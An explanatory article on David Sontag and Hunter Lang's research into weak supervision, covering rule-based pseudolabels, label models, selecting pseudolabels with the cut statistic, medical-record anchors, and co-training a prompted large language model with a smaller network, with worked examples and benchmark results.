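# David Sontag and Hunter Lang on weak supervision and co-training

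## Training a model on labels from rules and other models

Weak supervision means training a machine learning model on labels that come from crude rules or another model, instead of from people who have carefully examined each example. Ordinarily, a classifier learns from thousands of examples labeled by hand, such as reviews marked as positive or patients marked as having pneumonia. In medicine, a clinician usually has to read through charts to produce these labels, and the expense limits what anyone can build. *RELEAP*, a 2026 paper on health records, still describes labels from chart review as "time-intensive, costly, and unscalable". Rules cost far less, but they are often wrong and leave many examples unlabeled. Models trained on them nevertheless do well in many applications, and Hunter Lang and David Sontag have spent several years studying why this happens and how to improve the results.

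Sontag is a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT whose group develops machine learning for health care, and Lang completed a doctorate there in 2025. Their recurring co-author Aravindan Vijayaraghavan, of Northwestern University, worked with them on both papers that contain new theorems. The main works, including one that Lang wrote with Hoifung Poon of Microsoft Research, are these:

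- AAAI 2021: Lang and Poon (2020), in *Self-supervised self-supervision by combining deep learning and probabilistic logic*, built a system that starts from a few rules and proposes more.
- ICML 2022: Lang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models*, had a large language model and a smaller model label data for each other.
- NeurIPS 2022: Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, discarded the less trustworthy labels before training.
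- NeurIPS 2024: Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave conditions under which a model outperforms the weaker source of its labels.
- May 2025: Lang (2025), in *Learning from Weak Supervision*, drew the theory and the methods together in a doctoral thesis.

### From rules to a trained model

Suppose the task is to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The subset-selection paper introduces the standard pipeline with two rules. One labels a review positive if it contains the word "good", and the other labels it negative if it contains "bad". Each rule is a *labeling function*, which either labels an example or abstains. A label from a rule or a model is a *pseudolabel*, and the set of rules or model that supplies the pseudolabels is the *teacher*. Here are the two rules applied to ten invented reviews.

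| Review | True label | Pseudolabel |
|---|---|---|
| A good story, told with warmth | positive | positive |
| Good acting from the whole cast | positive | positive |
| So good that I went twice | positive | positive |
| Not a good film | negative | positive (wrong) |
| Bad script and worse lighting | negative | negative |
| Bad from the first scene to the last | negative | negative |
| Good cast, bad film, and I walked out | negative | none: the rules conflict |
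| I laughed all the way home | positive | none |
| Two hours I will never get back | negative | none |
| A masterpiece | positive | none |

Six of the ten reviews receive a pseudolabel, so the *coverage* is 60%. Five of those six pseudolabels are correct, so the *precision* is 5/6, or about 83%.

Labeling the review that contains both words requires a *label model*, a procedure that merges the outputs of several labeling functions into one pseudolabel. The simplest is a majority vote among the functions that do not abstain. With only two functions, the vote is a tie, which is counted as an abstention in the table. A third labeling function, which labels reviews containing "walked out" as negative, makes the vote two to one for negative. Coverage rises to 70% and precision to 6/7, about 86%.

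The last step is to train the *student* on the seven pseudolabeled reviews as if a person had labeled them. The goal is a model whose predictions match as many of the pseudolabels as possible. Training does not use the three uncovered reviews. The student is usually a pretrained network such as BERT, a language model from 2018. It turns each review into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and similar reviews get similar representations, so the student may label "A masterpiece" sensibly even though no rule mentions the word.

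Majority vote ignores how reliable each rule is. More elaborate label models estimate the accuracy of each labeling function, and some also allow for pairs of functions that tend to err together. They need only unlabeled data for this, because they can use how often the functions agree. A function that often disagrees with the others should probably get less weight. The idea goes back at least to Dawid and Skene's 1979 work on the error rates of human observers. *Data Programming* (2016), by Alexander Ratner and colleagues, turned it into a general method for creating large training sets, and *Snorkel* (2017), by Ratner, Bach and colleagues, built a complete system around it. In Snorkel's user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster by writing labeling functions than by labeling examples, and predictive performance was on average 45.5% better than after seven hours of hand labeling.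 Across two government collaborations and four public data sets, Snorkel came within an average of 3.6% of the performance achieved with large hand-curated training sets.

How much the label model contributes to this success is less clear. In their 2024 paper, Lang and colleagues point to benchmark results in which most methods for merging rules fail to beat majority vote by a significant margin when the trained students are compared. In the subset-selection experiments by Lang and colleagues, no method was consistently best either. With BERT as the student and every pseudolabel kept, majority vote led to 86.9% accuracy on Yelp reviews, against 76.4% for data programming. On a question-classification task, data programming did better, with 71.2% against 66.8% for majority vote.

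The teacher in this pipeline can also be a large language model. One can prompt the model to label each review, keep the answers in which it is confident, and treat the rest as uncovered. Lang's thesis calls language models in this role "synthetic annotators". They reduce the need for hand-written rules, but some of the pseudolabels are still wrong, and nobody knows in advance which.

### Views and conditional independence

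A rule makes systematic mistakes. The "good" rule mislabels "Not a good film" every time, along with most other reviews that negate the word. Lang and colleagues emphasize in the 2024 paper that the pseudolabel and the true label are both fixed functions of the example, so no separate random process corrupts the labels, and the common mathematical models of label noise do not fit. A sufficiently flexible student that reads the same words can learn the rule, including its mistakes.

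In one special case, the student cannot do so. For example, a chest X-ray and the radiologist's note about it are two *views*, or descriptions, of the same example. The rules use only the note, perhaps checking whether it mentions pneumonia, and the student gets only the image. Large public collections of X-rays get their labels in roughly this way, and the 2022 paper on subset selection bases its theoretical setting on them.

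Now add the assumption of *conditional independence*: once the true label is known, one view says nothing more about the other. Formally, for any set *A* of notes and any set *B* of images,

P(note in *A* and image in *B* | label) = P(note in *A* | label) × P(image in *B* | label).

Under this assumption, if the rules miss 20% of pneumonia cases, they miss 20% of the cases with dense shadows on the image and 20% of those with faint ones. No feature of the image helps to predict which cases the rules miss, so the student cannot learn to copy their mistakes.

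A small calculation shows how a student can make fewer errors than the rules that label its training data. Suppose there are 100 patients with pneumonia and 100 without, the rules are wrong about 20% of each group, and some pattern appears in the images of 90 of the sick patients and 10 of the healthy ones. Among these 100 images, the rules label 72 of the sick and 2 of the healthy as pneumonia, 74 in all. The best guess at the pseudolabel is therefore "pneumonia" when the pattern is present and, by the same arithmetic, "healthy" when it is absent. A student that follows this policy disagrees with the rules on 26% of patients but is wrong about only 10%, half the rules' error rate.

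The same numbers come out of a formula that Lang and colleagues use in their 2022 proof and credit to earlier work on noisy labels. Let α be the share of positive pseudolabels that are wrong and γ the share of negative ones that are wrong, and average each error rate over the two classes. Then

true error = (disagreement with the pseudolabels − (α + γ)/2) / (1 − α − γ).

Here that is (0.26 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.10. The formula requires α + γ < 1, meaning that the pseudolabels must carry some information. When this holds, anything that lowers the student's disagreement with the teacher also lowers its true error, even though some of the teacher's labels are wrong.

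The assumption is strong, as the 2022 paper acknowledges, and doubtful even for X-rays. The radiologist wrote the note while looking at the image, so a faint shadow is likely to lead to a hedged sentence. Keyword rules fail on hedged sentences, so their mistakes would be concentrated on images with faint shadows. The assumption clearly fails for film reviews, where the rules and the student use the same text.

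### Anchors in medical records

Sontag's group relied on conditional independence well before Lang's papers. In *Electronic medical record phenotyping using the anchor and learn framework* (2016), Halpern, Horng and colleagues wanted to infer simple facts about emergency patients from their records in real time, such as whether a patient has an infection, takes blood thinners or lives in a nursing home. Researchers in medical informatics call these facts phenotypes. For each phenotype, a physician names a few *anchors*, which are observations that meet two conditions.

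An anchor needs high precision, meaning that it must almost never be wrong when it is present. The phrase "from nursing home" is a good anchor because a patient whose record contains it nearly always lives in one. Many residents' records may lack the phrase, but an anchor doesn't need high coverage. An anchor must also be conditionally independent of the rest of the record, which means that once we know whether the patient lives in a nursing home, nothing else in the record should help predict whether the phrase appears. Neighboring words almost inevitably violate this condition because words in a sentence depend on one another, so the researchers deleted the three words on either side of each text anchor.

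They then removed the anchors from the records and trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from what was left whether an anchor had been there. This sounds like the wrong target, but the two conditions make it a usable one. If only residents have the phrase in their records, and it turns up in a fixed share *c* of those records whatever else they contain, then

P(anchor | rest of record) = *c* × P(resident | rest of record).

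The classifier's score is thus the desired probability multiplied by a constant, *c*. If *c* is 0.3, a score of 0.24 means an 80% chance that the patient is a resident. The method estimates *c* as the average score on held-out records that contain an anchor. For a new patient, it outputs 1 if an anchor is present and the classifier's score divided by *c* otherwise.

The group built 42 phenotypes from the records of 273,174 visits to one hospital, and each phenotype took about ten minutes of a physician's time. The group could check eight of them against answers that physicians had given at the end of the visit. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. AUC ranged from 0.90 for a weakened immune system to 0.97 for septic shock and pneumonia when the classifier used everything known by the time the patient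 was ready to leave the department. Six phenotypes had enough hand labels to train a classifier on 5,000 labeled patients for comparison. The anchor method, with 200,000 unlabeled patients, did better on five and worse on nursing home residence. Its advantage was larger early in the visit, when the record holds few obvious clues and a warning would be most useful.

This is good evidence that many cheap labels can replace a moderate number of expensive ones. It is weaker evidence for the independence assumption, which the group tried to satisfy when choosing anchors but could not guarantee. The data also all came from a single hospital.

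### A system that proposes its own rules

Lang and Poon describe anchor learning as an earlier, more restricted form of data programming, with stronger theoretical guarantees in return. Their own concern was the work of writing rules, which gets harder after the first few. A person who struggles to think of another rule can usually still judge a suggested one quickly.

Their system, S4, begins with a few seed words. It trains a neural network on the resulting pseudolabels and uses the network's predictions to refine the weights of the rules. Then it searches for a new word to turn into a rule. One way is to use attention, the weight the network puts on each word when it makes a decision. S4 picks a word that has high attention in reviews with one label and low attention in the others, and adds it automatically. It can also pick a feature whose examples still have very uncertain labels and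 ask an expert which label, if any, the feature indicates. Another kind of rule links two similar reviews and makes them more likely to share a label.

On IMDb film reviews, S4 reached 85.5% accuracy from six seed words and no human queries. From the same six words, Snorkel reached 76.6%, and S4's predecessor, which cannot add rules, reached 80.7%. The same kind of network trained on all 25,000 true labels reached 91.0%. On shorter reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, S4 reached only 73.0% from six words and needed linked pairs plus up to 20 expert queries to reach 81.4%.

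These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work with a human expert, because no person chose the words. Lang and Poon simulated the expert with a model trained on the true labels, and the six seeds were its top three words for each class. Their test with 20 words drawn at random from the simulated expert's longer list is a better indication of robustness. S4 still averaged 85.2% on IMDb, while its predecessor fell to 71.5% and Snorkel to 72.9%. The random words still came from a list of useful ones, but a mediocre start hurt S4, which could go on to find better rules, much less than it hurt the other two systems.

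Anyone who trains a model this way faces three practical questions that writing more rules won't answer. Which pseudolabels should go into the training set, given that dropping doubtful ones raises precision but lowers coverage? How can two imperfect models label data for each other so that both improve? And when should we expect the student to outperform its teacher if the two views are not independent, or if there is only one view?

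## Choosing which pseudolabels to train on

In their NeurIPS 2022 paper, Lang and colleagues added a step to the usual pipeline, ranking the pseudolabels and training only on the higher-ranked ones. This helps only if the remaining pseudolabels are precise enough to make up for the lower coverage. Because the training examples have no true labels, the ranking relies on the idea that similar examples usually share a label. A pseudolabel is therefore suspect when most nearby examples have a different one.

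### Scoring a pseudolabel by its neighbors

The ranking uses the *cut statistic*, a score that dates from 2004 and was originally a way to find mislabeled examples in ordinary training sets. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Turn every covered example into a representation with a pretrained model such as BERT.
2. Link two examples if either is among the other's 20 nearest neighbors.
3. Give each link the weight 1/(1 + distance), so that closer neighbors count for more.
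4. For each example, add up the weights of the links to neighbors with a different pseudolabel, and compare the total with what chance would produce.
5. Keep the fraction β of examples with the lowest scores, and train the student on them as usual.

For an example *i*, let *w*ᵢⱼ be the weight of its link to neighbor *j*, and let *p*ᵢ be the share of all pseudolabels that are the same as its own. If the pseudolabels were random draws in these overall proportions, each neighbor would disagree with probability 1 − *p*ᵢ. The score is then built from four quantities:

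- *J*ᵢ = the sum of *w*ᵢⱼ over the neighbors that disagree
- mean of *J*ᵢ under chance: μᵢ = (1 − *p*ᵢ) × Σ *w*ᵢⱼ
- variance of *J*ᵢ under chance: σᵢ² = *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) × Σ *w*ᵢⱼ²
- *Z*ᵢ = (*J*ᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

Suppose an example has four neighbors, each with weight 0.5, in a data set where half the pseudolabels are positive and half negative. The weights sum to 2 and their squares sum to 1, so *J* has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If one neighbor's pseudolabel differs from the example's, *J* is 0.5 and *Z* is −1. If three differ, *J* is 1.5 and *Z* is +1, so the example is among the first to be discarded.

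The comparison with chance matters when one label is rare. Suppose again that one of the four neighbors disagrees. If only 20% of pseudolabels match the example's own, *Z* is −2.75, because three matching neighbors would be unlikely by chance. If 80% match, *Z* is +0.25, because slightly more neighbors disagree than expected by chance.

In the film-review example, this would catch "Not a good film". With a decent representation, its neighbors are mostly complaints that the rules label negative, so its positive pseudolabel gets a high score and the review is dropped from the training set.

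A simpler way to rank pseudolabels is by the label model's own confidence. Many label models output probabilities, and one can keep the examples with the most decisive probabilities. But these depend only on how the rules voted. "Good acting from the whole cast" and "Not a good film" trigger the same single rule, so they get the same confidence and no cutoff can separate them. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) also points out that confidence is useful only when the probabilities are reliable. Those from majority vote tend to be very inaccurate. On Yelp reviews, the cut statistic picked more precise subsets than confidence did for all five label models that Lang and colleagues tried, and its advantage was especially clear with majority vote.

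Another option is to keep the suspect examples and give them their neighbors' majority label, but this largely failed to improve either the training labels or the student. One explanation is that rules are often wrong on hard examples near the boundary between classes. The neighbors' pseudolabels are wrong there too, so a correct pseudolabel may disagree with the majority. Relabeling that example adds an error, while discarding it only loses some data.

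### Results on WRENCH

The main experiments used *WRENCH* (2021), a public benchmark by Zhang, Yu and colleagues. Earlier data sets were often private or custom-made, which made methods hard to compare. Lang and colleagues combined seven of its text data sets with five label models and two pretrained students, BERT and its successor RoBERTa, for 70 combinations. For each combination, they tried values of β from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and chose the one with the highest accuracy on a hand-labeled validation set. They kept the other settings they had tuned for training on all the pseudolabels.

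Selection raised mean accuracy in 61 of the 70 combinations, and the average change was a gain of 3.65 points. The gains were very uneven, as one can see by averaging the ten combinations for each data set:

| Data set | Task | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval | relations in web text | 8.9 |
| TREC | types of question | 6.0 |
| Yelp | sentiment of reviews | 4.5 |
| ChemProt | relations between chemicals and proteins | 3.0 |
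| IMDb | sentiment of film reviews | 1.8 |
| YouTube | spam comments | 0.7 |
| AGNews | news topics | 0.5 |

The largest gain came on SemEval with BERT and data programming, where accuracy rose from 71.97% to 91.07%. On AGNews with BERT and majority vote, accuracy fell from 86.59% to 86.26%. With FlyingSquid, another label model, SemEval accuracy was 31.83% for both students in every run. The students were probably giving every example the same label, which filtering could not fix.

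Selection helped even though the cut statistic used the same representation that the student started from, so the student evidently did not make all the same corrections by itself during training. A better representation helped further. On IMDb with majority vote, BERT reached 78.3% without selection, 81.9% when ordinary BERT supplied the representation for the cut statistic, and 87.2% when the representation came from a BERT already trained on sentiment in another data set. Selection also worked without a large pretrained model. On a table of 13 census features, it raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 50.7 to 58.0 with majority vote. The number of neighbors mattered less. On TREC with RoBERTa, every value from 5 to 80 gave between 72% and 77%, against about 66% with no selection.

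The paper also compares the method with COSINE, which trains the student in several rounds and lets it label examples that no rule covers. COSINE has the higher mean accuracy in 44 of the 70 combinations and the cut statistic in 24, with two ties. The gap can be large in either direction. On IMDb with BERT and the Dawid-Skene label model, COSINE reached 91.5% and the cut statistic 80.2%. On SemEval with BERT and majority vote, the cut statistic reached 92.5% and COSINE 86.8%. A single round of training on filtered data is therefore a good option when compute is limited, though usually not the most accurate one. The cut statistic can also be used to pick the data for each of COSINE's rounds.

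An independent retest gives stronger support for selecting pseudolabels than for using the cut statistic to do it. In *Characterizing the Impacts of Semi-supervised Learning for Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2023), Li, Zhang and colleagues tried many combinations of filtering, relabeling and learning from uncovered examples. With RoBERTa and Snorkel's label model, filtering alone raised average accuracy on six text data sets from 80.5% to 82.6%. But when they paired each kind of filter with the best choice of the other techniques, filtering by confidence matched filtering by the cut statistic within the error bars on every data set except ChemProt.

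Li and colleagues also had more success with relabeling. They let the student revise the training labels as it learned, instead of copying labels from neighbors. Relabeling alone brought the average to 82.5%, and adding filtering brought it to 84.1%, still well short of the 94.3% from training on true labels.

### Why fewer pseudolabels can be better

The theory in the 2022 paper covers the special case of two conditionally independent views. Its short derivation starts from the earlier formula that converts a student's disagreement with the pseudolabels into the student's true error.

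Let *a* be the share of truly positive examples that the student labels negative, and *b* the share of truly negative ones that it labels positive. The shares of positive and negative pseudolabels that are wrong are again α and γ. Among examples with a positive pseudolabel, a share 1 − α really are positive, and the student labels *a* of these negative. The other α are really negative, and the student labels 1 − *b* of these negative. Therefore

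P(student negative | pseudolabel positive) = (1 − α)*a* + α(1 − *b*).

This step needs independence. Without it, the student might miss more of the positives that the rules catch than of positives in general, and *a* would be the wrong number to use. By the same reasoning,

P(student positive | pseudolabel negative) = (1 − γ)*b* + γ(1 − *a*).

The average of the two left-hand sides is the disagreement with the pseudolabels, and (*a* + *b*)/2 is the true error, with both classes given equal weight. Averaging the right-hand sides gives

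disagreement = (1 − α − γ) × true error + (α + γ)/2,

and solving for the true error gives the earlier formula.

When we compare two students, the term (α + γ)/2 cancels. The gap between their true errors is the gap between their disagreements with the pseudolabels, divided by 1 − α − γ. Noisy pseudolabels thus magnify whatever error comes from having a finite sample. Theorem 1 combines this with a standard bound on the sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained student's true error exceeds that of the best student of its kind by at most about

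1/(1 − α − γ) × √[(*V* + log(1/δ)) / (*n* × coverage × *r*)],

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here *V* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the student is, *n* is the number of examples before any are left out, and *r* is the share of the rarer pseudolabel among those given. Precision enters through the first factor, and coverage through the square root.

Suppose the rules label 10,000 examples and both error rates are 0.25. The part of the bound that selection changes is 1/(0.5 × √10,000) = 0.020. If we keep the best 60% and both error rates fall to 0.10, it becomes 1/(0.8 × √6,000), or about 0.016, so the bound improves even with 4,000 fewer examples. With error rates of 0.10, we could discard up to about 61% of the data before it returned to 0.020. If selection only lowered the error rates to 0.20, keeping 60% would give about 0.022, and it would be better to train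 on everything.

This calculation assumes the class balance stays fixed, but selection may change it. If the classes start out even and one falls to 20% of the selected data, the 0.016 grows to about 0.026 on the same scale, which cancels the benefit. Lang and colleagues saw a similar problem in their experiments, where students did poorly at very small β because there was less data and the classes could be unbalanced. Ranking each class separately can avoid the imbalance when the true class proportions are known.

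The theorem gives a reason to expect a tradeoff, but it does not explain the WRENCH results, because independence is rarely exact and those experiments had only one view. The proof also needs a modified cut statistic that scores each example against a separate reference sample, because the original makes each example's selection depend on the others. The paper acknowledges that, outside the special case, existing theory did not explain why students do well on examples that no rule covers.

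### Using hand labels to choose β or to train

Choosing β takes hand-labeled validation data, which weak supervision is supposed to reduce the need for. The WRENCH validation sets in the main experiments average more than 2,500 examples. If there is no validation data, Lang and colleagues suggest β = 0.6, which gave the best median gain, 1.7 points. They chose this value from results on the same data sets, so it may do less well on new ones. They had also used validation labels to tune the other settings.

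They therefore repeated the majority-vote experiments with only 100 random validation examples, which they used to choose both β and when to stop training. The large gains remained. With BERT, selection raised accuracy from 65.3% to 74.5% on TREC and from 85.6% to 92.4% on SemEval. Most of the smaller gains shrank or disappeared. On IMDb with BERT, the gain fell from 3.5 points to 0.6, and on ChemProt selection slightly lowered accuracy for both students.

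Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, also found that a small validation set is enough, but argued that it is better used for training. They tested five weak supervision methods, not including the cut statistic, on eight WRENCH data sets. Without hand-labeled validation data, the students barely beat the pseudolabels. With it, they were clearly better, but a student trained directly on the full validation set beat them in almost every case. Direct training often won with far fewer labels too. It trailed COSINE with fewer than five hand labels per class, but overtook it on most classification tasks with 10 to 20.

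The 100-example test provides 50 labels per class on a two-class task, about 17 on TREC and about 10 on ChemProt and SemEval. This is around or above the level at which Zhu and colleagues found direct training better. The comparison is less clear for SemEval, where the cut statistic was much better than COSINE in several combinations.

Hand labels and pseudolabels can also be used together. Zhu and colleagues trained on all the pseudolabels and then continued on the hand labels, and this simple method matched or beat more sophisticated ones that had the same second stage. The second stage worked best when a good share of the hand labels contradicted the pseudolabels, because those examples can correct the rules' systematic mistakes. With 50 hand labels per class, training on pseudolabels first added less than one point on six of the eight data sets.

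Newer benchmarks suggest that the WRENCH tasks were too easy to settle the question. In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured how many hand labels a model trained on them alone needs to match one trained first on pseudolabels and then on hand labels. On four of six older data sets it needed fewer than 200, in line with the 2023 result. On two new tasks, sorting products into 31 types and banking queries into 77, it needed more than 1,000. On a third, spotting unfair terms in online contracts, it still hadn't caught up after using all 200 available labels.

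Part of this disagreement comes from counting labels in total instead of per class. With 77 classes, 1,000 labels is only 13 per class, close to the range in which the 2023 paper found direct training catching up. The catch-up point can also be misleading when the two curves run close together. On ChemProt, better rules moved it from about 800 labels to about 1,600, measured by F1. But pseudolabels helped much more when there were few hand labels, raising accuracy from 50.4% to 62.5% with 100 and only from 77.3% to 77.8% with 803. The count also leaves out the labeled examples that people consulted when writing the rules, about 250 for some of the tasks.

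Theory gives some support to using pseudolabels and hand labels together. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) studied how much a student should rely on each of several weak teachers. They constructed two situations with the same unlabeled data and pseudolabels but different best weightings of the teachers, so no method can always choose the best weighting without hand labels. They also proved that using both kinds of label can beat every method that uses the hand labels alone, if hand labels are scarce relative to the complexity of the task and the best mix of teachers captures most of the signal. The proofs concern linear students, so they are only suggestive for a network like BERT.

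On this evidence, someone with 100 hand labels should usually train on them after the pseudolabels, not just use them to choose β. Whether selecting pseudolabels still helps in that case is less clear. Zhang and colleagues tried ARS2, which also ranks and selects pseudolabels, and found no consistent improvement over plain majority vote. The closest test of the cut statistic is Lang and colleagues' experiment with ASTRA, which trains on pseudolabels and a few hand labels together. They set β's schedule in advance, starting at 0.6 and raising it each round. On SemEval, the cut statistic raised accuracy from 82.7% to 91.1% with the smallest set of hand labels and from 87.6% to 91.2% with the largest. On TREC, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points with the smallest set and lowered it by 1.2 with the largest. Selection may therefore still help where an example's neighbors reveal the rules' errors,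 but the evidence for this comes from only two data sets.

Hand labels can also improve the teacher or the filter. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) uses them to repair the rules, which improved rules written by a language model on eight of nine data sets. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) took the labels from a different data set. Their teacher is a small language model. They used existing labeled exam questions to train a separate network to predict from the teacher's internal representation whether its answer is correct, then used that network to filter the teacher's answers to other multiple-choice questions.

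In one case, a teacher with 1 billion parameters, which was right 43.1% of the time, labeled data for a student with 13 billion. The student's accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.1% after training on the teacher's most confident answers, and to 80.9% after training on the answers the filter ranked as most reliable. Training on true labels gave 81.2%. Filtering this way removes the need for hand labels on a new task when a similar labeled task exists. The filter worked less well when the task's format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

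## Co-training: two models that label data for each other

So far, a teacher has produced pseudolabels for a student. In *co-training*, two models take turns in these roles. Each model uses a different view of the examples and trains on the other's pseudolabels. Blum and Mitchell introduced the method in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998) for tasks with few hand-labeled examples and many unlabeled ones.

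### Web pages and the links that point to them

Blum and Mitchell's main example is sorting web pages. One view of a page is the words on it, and the other is the words in the links that lead to it. A link that reads "my advisor" probably leads to a faculty member's page. A model that uses link text can therefore label that page as a faculty page, and a model that uses page text can train on the label. The second model may then learn that the phrase "research interests" is typical of faculty pages.

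Their experiment looked for course home pages among 1,051 pages from four computer science departments. About 22% were course pages. The procedure started with 12 labeled pages, three of them course pages, and ran as follows:

1. Train one simple classifier on the page words and another on the link words.
2. From a random pool of 75 unlabeled pages, let each classifier pick the one page it is most confident is a course page and the three it is most confident are not.
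3. Add these pages and their pseudolabels to the training set that both classifiers use.
4. Refill the pool and repeat, for 30 rounds in total.

Co-training reduced the page classifier's error rate to 6.2%, from 12.9% when it was trained on the 12 labeled pages alone. The link classifier's error rate fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain so few words. When the two classifiers' probabilities were multiplied, the error rate was 5.0% with co-training and 11.1% without it. These are averages over five random splits of one small data set, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

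Blum and Mitchell also proved that a crude rule and unlabeled data can be enough to learn an accurate classifier. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- Either view alone is sufficient to determine the label.
- The two views are conditionally independent given the label.
- Some algorithm can learn the task from the second view even when random errors corrupt its training labels.
- A rule on the first view is *weakly useful*: it flags a non-negligible share of examples, and these are positive noticeably more often than average.

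Take the rule that a page containing "handouts" is a course page. Suppose that 220 of 1,000 pages are course pages and that the word appears on 50 pages, 30 of which are course pages. The rule misses 190 of the 220 course pages (86%) and wrongly flags 20 of the other 780 (3%). Under conditional independence, these mistakes are random as far as the link classifier can tell. It can learn from the labels as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1, and here they add up to 0.89. In general, if *p* is the share of positives, *c* the share of examples the rule flags, and *q* the share of flagged examples that are positive, then

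sum of the error rates = 1 − *c*(*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

Any rule with *q* > *p* therefore gives a sum below 1, though a sum close to 1 means that learning takes far more data. (These rates are shares of each true class, whereas α and γ in the earlier formula were shares of each pseudolabel.)

The proof needs only one step, in which the rule labels the data and the second model learns from those labels, so it doesn't justify going back and forth for 30 rounds. The independence assumption is also doubtful here. Blum and Mitchell found it somewhat plausible because the people who link to a page usually didn't write it, but they added that the theorem's power was a reason to doubt the assumption.

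### A language model as one of the pair

Co-training needs a reasonably good first model, which earlier work mostly trained on a few hand labels. In the ICML 2022 paper, Lang and colleagues instead started with a prompted large language model, either GPT-3 or T0, and paired it with DeBERTa, a much smaller pretrained network similar to BERT. The smaller model takes less compute to run, so it is useful on its own after co-training.

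The two views are less distinct than page words and link words, because both come from the same text. DeBERTa's view is its own representation of the text. The large model's view depends on how much access the researchers have to it.

With GPT-3, they could see the probabilities of possible next words but could not change the model. They wrote four prompts, each containing one labeled example followed by the text to classify. The four prompts act like labeling functions, and the trainable part is a small label model. If φᵢ is the list of word probabilities from prompt *i*, the label model computes

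class probabilities = softmax( Σ *v*ᵢ × ReLU(*W*ᵢφᵢ) ).

The matrix *W*ᵢ rescales the probabilities from prompt *i*, and *v*ᵢ is that prompt's weight. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the label model can ignore a prompt's unreliable answers, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. The list φᵢ also includes frequent words that are not class names. In a question-sorting task, for example, GPT-3 often answered "Date", which the label model learned to associate with the class "Number".

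The starting values of *W*ᵢ come from an existing method, Calibrate Before Use, which gives GPT-3 an input with no content, such as "N/A", and divides later probabilities by the ones it gave for that input. Suppose GPT-3 assigns 0.7 to "positive" and 0.3 to "negative" for "N/A". A review that gets 0.6 and 0.4 then scores 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, so its pseudolabel is negative.

One round of co-training then has four steps:

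1. The label model labels every unlabeled training example. The half with the most confident labels goes to DeBERTa, with a small minimum number for each class so that none disappears.
2. DeBERTa trains on these pseudolabels. Only its last layers change.
3. DeBERTa labels every example, and the cut statistic picks the half whose pseudolabels agree best with those of their neighbors.
4. The label model trains on this half.

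The selected share rises by 10 percentage points each round, from 50% in the first to 90% in the fifth. Unlike Blum and Mitchell's procedure, this one discards the old pseudolabels each round and labels everything again, so an early mistake doesn't have to stay in the training set. Both models also restart from their initial weights, which limits the effect of one bad round.

T0's weights were public, so the researchers could compute gradients through the model. Retraining all 3 billion parameters would have taken too much computation, so they trained a *soft prompt* of 20 artificial "words" placed in front of the text. Each word is a list of 2,048 adjustable numbers, so they trained 40,960 numbers in total and left T0 itself fixed. T0 got a written question about each text but no labeled examples. Its internal representations were also available, so the researchers could use the cut statistic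 to select the examples that each model labeled for the other.

### What co-training added

The tests used four data sets. The task in RTE and CB is to decide whether one passage implies another, in TREC to sort questions into six types, and in BoolQ to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. The researchers left out BoolQ with GPT-3 because of the number of queries, and TREC with T0 because T0 had already trained on it. All figures are accuracies in percent.

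| Large model and data set | Large model before | Large model after | DeBERTa trained once | DeBERTa after co-training | DeBERTa on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, RTE | 62.8 | 64.9 | 67.2 | 67.4 | 93.3 |
| GPT-3, CB | 76.8 | 83.5 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 95.2 |
| GPT-3, TREC | 77.2 | 78.3 | 63.3 | 80.6 | 96.7 |
| T0, RTE | 68.9 | 87.0 | – | 86.3 | 93.3 |
| T0, CB | 58.9 | 67.9 | – | 67.9 | 95.2 |
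| T0, BoolQ | 56.4 | 49.1 | – | 48.9 | 86.1 |

For GPT-3, the "large model" columns refer to the label model on top of it. DeBERTa has no accuracy of its own before training, so the nearest comparison is a DeBERTa trained once on GPT-3's outputs, merged by Snorkel's label model. On TREC, this comparison overstates the benefit of co-training, because Snorkel's merged labels were only 65.2% accurate, while the new label model was 77.2% accurate before any co-training. Much of DeBERTa's 17-point advantage therefore probably comes from better initial pseudolabels.

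Calibrating and merging the prompts also explains much of the improvement over ordinary prompting. GPT-3 with four examples in one prompt averaged 58.7% on RTE, 45.2% on CB and 60.2% on TREC. Calibrate Before Use raised these to 60.4%, 60.7% and 69.7%. The new label model exceeded those scores before co-training, which added another 2.1, 6.7 and 1.1 points. Another baseline, a smaller model fine-tuned on two hand-labeled examples per class, reached 52.8%, 84.4% and 54.8%.

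Co-training succeeded most clearly on RTE with T0, where both models came close to what they achieve with all the true labels. GPT-3 had little room to improve on the same task. Even with every true label, its label model reached only 67.8%, so the four prompts' probabilities probably contained little more information about the answer.

Co-training with T0 did worse on the other two data sets, for different reasons. CB has only 250 training examples, which left 112 for the soft prompt in the first round. The soft prompt overfitted, its confident pseudolabels got worse, and the two models ended up making almost identical predictions. On BoolQ, the initial pseudolabels were too poor. T0 started at 56.4%, below the roughly 62% that always giving the more common answer would score. After the first round of training, the error rates of DeBERTa's selected pseudolabels for the two classes added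 up to 0.93, just under the limit of 1 in Blum and Mitchell's theorem. By the next round, the sum for T0's selected pseudolabels was 0.98.

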